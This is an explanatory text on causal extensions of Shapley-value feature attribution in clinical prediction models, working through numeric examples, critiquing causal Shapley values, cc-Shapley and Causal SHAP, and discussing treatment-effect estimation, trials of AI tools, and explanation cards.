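An ordinary attribution score contains no causal knowledge, such as a drug trial's finding that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Several research groups have tried to add such knowledge by combining Shapley values with a description of what causes what.

### Observing a value and changing it

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the earlier example of two blood markers, M rises with both cancer and inflammation, and the second marker measures inflammation alone. The graph is

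$$\text{cancer} \rightarrow M \leftarrow \text{inflammation}$$

Half of the people in that example have cancer, including everyone with an M of 20. A doctor who measures an M of 20 can therefore be certain of the diagnosis. If a researcher instead injected people with the marker substance until their M reached 20, only half of them would have cancer, as before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

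$$P(\text{cancer} \mid M = 20) = 1, \qquad P(\text{cancer} \mid do(M = 20)) = 0.5$$

The term $do(M=20)$ means that someone sets M to 20 regardless of what would normally determine it. In the graph, this intervention deletes every arrow that points to M and leaves the others in place. M then carries no information about cancer, because cancer no longer affects it.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, used interventions to fill in the inputs that SHAP treats as absent. They draw the missing values from the distribution that would result if someone set the inputs in the group $S$ to the patient's values:

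$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same, so the scores still add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

Suppose a model of heart disease risk has weight and blood pressure as inputs but uses only blood pressure, adding 0.5 percentage points of risk per mmHg. Each extra kilogram raises blood pressure by 1 mmHg on average. A patient is 10 kg heavier than average and has blood pressure 20 mmHg above average, so the predicted risk is 10 percentage points above average. The marginal version of SHAP gives all 10 points to blood pressure.

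With causal Shapley values, setting the weight first raises the expected blood pressure by 10 mmHg and the prediction by 5 points, and then setting the blood pressure adds the other 5. In the opposite order, blood pressure adds all 10 points and weight adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives weight a score of 2.5 and blood pressure a score of 7.5. Weight gets credit for its indirect effect through blood pressure, even though the model does not use the weight value.

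These scores assume that weight affects blood pressure. Heskes and colleagues show that four different graphs can fit the same data and produce different scores. Applied to this patient, their formulas give:

| Link between weight and blood pressure | Score of weight | Score of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight affects blood pressure | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Blood pressure affects weight | 0 | 10 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | 10 |
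| Each affects the other | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Researchers must use medical knowledge to choose between these graphs. They do not need to know every arrow, but they must put the inputs in a rough causal order and decide whether inputs at the same level share a common cause or influence each other. The published implementation also assumes that the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, which suits blood pressure better than a yes-or-no input such as asthma.

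Some researchers average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. Weight and blood pressure would then score 5 each. Heskes and colleagues think this method may suit events with a clear order in time, but they found it unstable. In one of their examples, a network detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and each input scores 0.25. Adding an arrow of zero strength between the inputs changes the scores to 0 and 0.5, although the data and the network stay the same.

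The team tested causal Shapley values on bicycle rentals in Washington. On two days, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions to the temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed them to the season, which reflects that 13°C is cool for October but warm for December. This explanation is more natural, but the test could not show that it was more accurate, because nobody knows the correct scores.

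In the slides *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur, one of the method's inventors, lists some uses in health research. One study applied the method to predictions of death among haemodialysis patients. Another examined how socioeconomic differences relate to the spread of COVID-19, and considered three plausible causal graphs. A conclusion that holds under all three is less likely to result from a mistaken arrow in one of them.

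Causal Shapley values do not quite answer the model question, because they include the effects of a change in one input on the others. They also do not answer the patient question, because $f$ is still the model's prediction. In the pneumonia model, asthma would keep its negative score even if the graph of the inputs were perfect, because setting asthma to "present" lowers the prediction and the graph does not include the intensive care that kept these patients alive.

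A score can be a poor guide to treatment even when the causal model is right. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* (2022) uses Shapley values to estimate why a patient walks abnormally, for example with the feet turned inwards because of a twisted thigh bone. The paper warns that if a surgeon rotates the bone by the amount the score suggests, the result may differ from the score, because a treatment can change several variables at once and patients may compensate by walking differently.

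### Grouping inputs that change together

In *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, Liu and Ungar (2021) propose using medical knowledge more simply, by grouping inputs that treatments usually change together and then computing the scores. For example, drugs for high blood pressure rarely change only the systolic or only the diastolic value, so a doctor has little use for a separate score for each.

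They tried this on a model that predicts survival from American health survey data, and a medical student chose the groups. Systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and the difference between them all ranked below a measure of poverty when scored separately, but blood pressure ranked behind only age and gender when scored as a single input.

Combining inputs into groups makes the ranking easier to use, but it requires training a new model on the combined inputs, so the ranking does not explain the original model. Each group also needs to match something a doctor can change. One group in the study, "cardiovascular risk", combined body mass index, cholesterol and race, and no treatment changes all three.

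### cc-Shapley and the two markers

The method in *cc-Shapley* is meant to stop helper variables, such as the inflammation marker, from receiving scores. It observes the input whose score it is computing but sets the other inputs by intervention:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_j, do(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(S)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

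Here $Y$ is the actual outcome, not the model's prediction. In the two-marker example, let $Y$ be the disease signal, which is 10 in people with cancer and 0 in everyone else.

Inflammation's score is the average of two differences. The first is zero because inflammation alone is unrelated to cancer. The second is calculated after setting M, which deletes the arrows from cancer and inflammation to M. A person's inflammation value then still gives no information about cancer, so the second difference is also zero.

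For a person with cancer and no inflammation, M is 10. On its own, this value leaves the expected disease signal at its average of 5. With inflammation set to 0, an M of 10 implies a disease signal of 10, which is 5 above average. M therefore scores 2.5, the average of 0 and 5. The table compares three methods for all four kinds of people. Each cell gives M's score, then inflammation's.

| Person | Marginal SHAP | Causal Shapley values | cc-Shapley |
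|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer, no inflammation | −10, +5 | −7.5, +2.5 | −5, 0 |
| No cancer, inflammation | 0, −5 | −2.5, −2.5 | −2.5, 0 |
| Cancer, no inflammation | 0, +5 | +2.5, +2.5 | +2.5, 0 |
| Cancer, inflammation | +10, −5 | +7.5, −2.5 | +5, 0 |

cc-Shapley removes the false impression that inflammation protects against cancer. Causal Shapley values only halve the inflammation scores, because the model really does subtract inflammation from M. The researchers behind *cc-Shapley* saw the same problem in their breakfast simulation, where causal Shapley values still gave a large breakfast a negative score for diabetes.

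After the correction, the scores no longer add up to the output. In the third row they sum to 2.5, although the output is 5 above average. cc-Shapley also does not describe any particular model, so it cannot show that a hospital's model relies on the inflammation marker.

cc-Shapley also does not answer the patient question. M gets a high score because it is a sign of cancer, but lowering M would not treat the disease. A related method, do-Shapley, intervenes on every input, including the one it scores, and gives both markers zero. The cc-Shapley paper counts this as a weakness, since M is clearly informative. But zero is the right score for a doctor deciding whether to lower M. cc-Shapley is better suited to a laboratory looking for markers that are signs of a disease.

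cc-Shapley requires a causal graph that includes the outcome and has no unmeasured common causes. The researchers tested it on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with eight inputs and an outcome. An algorithm was able to recover the graphs from the data because the relationships were linear and the noise was not normally distributed. When a second input distorted the link between an input and the outcome mainly through collider bias, cc-Shapley's corrected estimate stayed close to the simple association between that first input and the outcome, while the estimate from an ordinary regression that included the second input often moved far from it.

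In the simulated diabetes patients, body mass index recovered its positive score. In the protein data, PKC kept the slight positive association it had on its own. The protein result is weaker evidence, since agreement with a simple association does not prove that a score is correct. The calculation is also slow because the program has to fit two models for each possible group of other inputs, and with ten inputs, each input has 512 such groups.

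### Causal SHAP learns the graph from data

Few hospitals have a complete causal graph of their patients' records. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an algorithm to construct the graph. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent after controlling for some of the others. In one of the paper's simulations, smoking and stress raise both lung cancer risk and coffee consumption. Coffee drinkers therefore have a higher risk, but coffee is unrelated to risk among people with the same smoking and stress levels, so the algorithm removes the link between coffee and lung cancer.

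A second algorithm estimates the strength of each remaining arrow. The effect of an input along a path is the product of the strengths on that path. In another simulation, each point on a diet scale raises body mass index by 0.4 and each unit of body mass index raises cardiovascular risk by 1.5, so the effect of diet is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Adding up all the paths from input $i$ to the outcome gives its total effect $W_i$. The method then multiplies a causal Shapley value $\psi_i$ by the input's share of all the effects, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction:

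$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}, \qquad \phi_i = \gamma_i \psi_i \cdot \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{\sum_j \gamma_j \psi_j}$$

In the lung cancer simulation, the method correctly gave coffee a score of zero, while an ordinary version of SHAP gave it 1.95. The method also came closer than five others to the scores that smoking and stress received in a model without coffee.

However, the formula counts the strength of an effect twice, once through the model and once through $\gamma_i$. In that simulation, each unit of smoking adds 2 to the risk and each unit of stress adds 1.2, so the shares are 0.625 and 0.375. Suppose a model has learned these effects perfectly, and a person smokes one unit more than average but has two units less stress. The correct contributions are +2 and −2.4, and the prediction is 0.4 below average. Weighting turns the contributions into +1.25 and −0.9, which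 add up to +0.35. To make them add up to −0.4, the method has to multiply both by about −1.14. Smoking then scores −1.4 and low stress +1.0, so the formula makes smoking seem to protect this person against lung cancer, even though the graph is correct.

The method also fails for tests that detect a disease by its effects. Neither M nor inflammation causes cancer, so every $W_i$ in the two-marker example is zero and the shares are undefined.

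Ng and colleagues also applied the method to data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They gave a model the inputs one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how well it predicted at each step. The average area under the curve was 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best competing methods. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.02. A method also does well on this test by ranking predictive inputs highly, whether or not they are causes, so one that correctly gave zero to a strongly predictive but non-causal marker could score worse.

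Causal SHAP combines the model's predictions with estimated effects on the outcome, so its scores measure neither how the model uses an input nor how changing that input would affect the patient. The causal graph is also uncertain because the data often fit several graphs, and the method averages the estimated effects over them. If an input has an effect of 4 in one graph and 0 in another, the average is 2, which is wrong under both graphs.

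### When the graph is wrong

All three methods produce a precise score even when the graph leaves out an important cause. Suppose that in the earlier example, where insulin had no effect on the kidneys, 20% of patients have diabetes, and 80% of those with diabetes take insulin. No other patients take it. Kidney disease affects 30% of patients with diabetes and 10% of the others. If the records do not include diabetes, researchers will find kidney disease in 30% of insulin users and 11% of other patients.

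No recorded variable explains this difference, so an algorithm that removes links between statistically independent variables would keep the link between insulin and kidney disease. A researcher who knew that the prescriptions came first would probably draw the arrow from insulin to the disease. The estimated effect would then be 19 percentage points instead of zero.

Ordinary SHAP has the same weakness, but readers have more reason to believe a score labelled "causal". Heskes and colleagues themselves warn that people often trust explanation tools too much and overestimate how well they understand a system.

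This is a strong argument against learning a graph from hospital records and showing doctors the resulting scores without further checks. It is a weaker argument against drawing a graph by hand, because a kidney specialist could point out that diabetes was missing. People who interpret ordinary SHAP scores causally also make causal assumptions, but they have no graph for a specialist to check.

None of the three papers reports a test with clinicians or patients, and Heskes and colleagues leave user studies to later work. The cardiologists in the study by Haas and colleagues saw ordinary SHAP scores, so their reactions do not show how doctors would use causal scores. A useful experiment would show clinicians both ordinary and causal scores for the same patients. Brown and colleagues note that several earlier studies with clinicians tested only one type of explanation.

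Such an experiment should include some scores based on a wrong graph. The survey by Gambetti and colleagues describes a study of SHAP explanations with 112 clinicians and developers, in which the clinicians wanted explanations to be clinically plausible. A graph drawn from medical knowledge will tend to produce plausible scores, so clinicians might accept them even when the model or the graph is wrong.

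### Estimating the effect of a treatment directly

Researchers who want to know what a treatment does can estimate its effect without explaining a prediction model at all. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, define the effect for patients with characteristics $x$ as

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\bigr]$$

where $Y(1)$ is a patient's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Under three assumptions, however, researchers can compare treated and untreated patients who have the same characteristics. The treatment must be well defined, so that a treated patient's recorded outcome really is $Y(1)$. Patients of every kind must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. And the records must contain all the confounders.

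The pneumonia example shows the advantage of estimating a treatment's effect directly. When doctors gave intensive care to a random 30% of the asthma patients, the attribution score for asthma was +2 points. Comparing treated and untreated asthma patients shows that intensive care lowers the risk of death by 10 points, from 15% to 5%. When every asthma patient received intensive care, the score was −5, but a direct estimate is impossible because there is no untreated group. An analyst who checks the second assumption will discover this before doctors discharge any patients.

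Shapley values can still be useful, as long as readers know which quantity they divide up. They describe doctors' decisions when applied to a model of who gets treated, and show which characteristics go with a larger or smaller benefit when applied to $\tau(x)$. A patient's age could have a high score for the risk of death but a score of zero for the benefit of a drug, if the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same amount.

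Brockschmidt and colleagues instead divide the confounding, which they define as the difference between the observed comparison and the true effect, among the recorded characteristics. In the earlier example of a cancer drug with no effect, 28% of treated and 52% of untreated patients died, because doctors mostly gave the drug to fit patients. Fitness is the only recorded characteristic, so its score is the full confounding of −24 percentage points. Researchers would learn from this score that they must record fitness in their next study. But the method assumes that the estimate using all the recorded characteristics is the true effect, so it cannot detect a confounder missing from the records.

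### Testing the tool as an intervention

A hospital also needs to know whether patients do better when doctors use a tool, which depends on more than the accuracy of its estimates. In *AI as an intervention*, Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue that a tool that changes doctors' decisions is itself an intervention on the patient. They want developers to decide which outcome to improve, then work backwards to the model.

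Their example is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram. To train it, developers need to know which patients have the disease, and they know this only for those who also had a heart ultrasound. Suppose the model detects the disease in 80% of people who have it and correctly rules it out in 90% of people without it. If 30% of the scanned patients have the disease, 77% of the model's positive results are correct. If a hospital uses the model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, and only 5% of them have the disease, just 30% of positive results are correct, a drop that no explanation of a single prediction would reveal.

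Joshi and colleagues recommend several checks before a full trial, including a silent trial, in which the model runs but doctors do not see its output. One such trial found that a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants did worse than expected, partly because the infants' ages differed from those in the training data. Developers can also use past records to estimate how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the tool. For tools that recommend treatments, they advise using methods that estimate causal effects from the start. They also recommend calculating how far unmeasured confounding could change the results.

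The strongest test is a randomised trial that compares care with and without the tool. If fewer patients die with the tool, a hospital has good reason to use it even if nobody can say which part of the display helped. A tool with correct causal scores might still save nobody if its warnings come too late. The main drawback is that trials are slow and expensive, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that even flexible trial designs may not keep up with new versions of a model. A trial also measures the average effect of using the tool, so a doctor who wants to treat a particular input to the model still needs evidence about that treatment.

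*Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* (2026) recommends emulating a trial with patient records where a real one is not feasible. Researchers would have to specify the action that follows an alert as well as the model that raises it, because the same sepsis alert could lead to antibiotics at one hospital and only a second blood test at another.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose a more modest remedy for misleading scores. Developers would attach an explanation card to each explanation that states in plain language which conclusions the explanation supports, so that readers don't have to work this out alone.

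In the heart disease example, the card shows the age scores of the patient and the 50 most similar patients. The program also varies each patient's age and records the smallest and largest resulting changes in the prediction. If these two values are close together, the doctor may conclude that the plotted scores show roughly how the predicted risk changes with age. If they are far apart, the card carries a warning against this conclusion.

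The researchers also prove a guarantee. If the score of each of $d$ inputs depends almost entirely on that input's own value, with a remaining variance of at most $\varepsilon$, an additive model can approximate the predictions for these patients with a mean squared error of at most

$$d^2 \varepsilon$$

With ten inputs and a remaining standard deviation of 1 percentage point per score, the guarantee allows a typical error of up to 10 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but a doctor would learn more from the limits on the card than from the guarantee.

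A card for a counterfactual explanation states the conditions under which the advice holds. In one example, the model will approve a loan if the applicant saves at least 100 Deutschmarks, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in other inputs, such as the applicant's job, may alter the decision. A similar card for the heart failure tool could state whether a rise in a patient's haemoglobin would still lower the predicted risk if their kidney values changed at the same time.

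These cards address only the model question. Günther and colleagues point out that their doctor wants to decide whether to trust a prediction, not to learn about causes in the real world. A hospital could add a warning to the cards, such as "This does not show that raising haemoglobin would help the patient." A similar warning reduced causal misreadings in the salary experiment.

Günther and colleagues also suggest that cards could help developers comply with the European Union's AI Act. The act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The researchers have not yet tested the cards with users, so it is unknown whether doctors with a card would make fewer mistakes.
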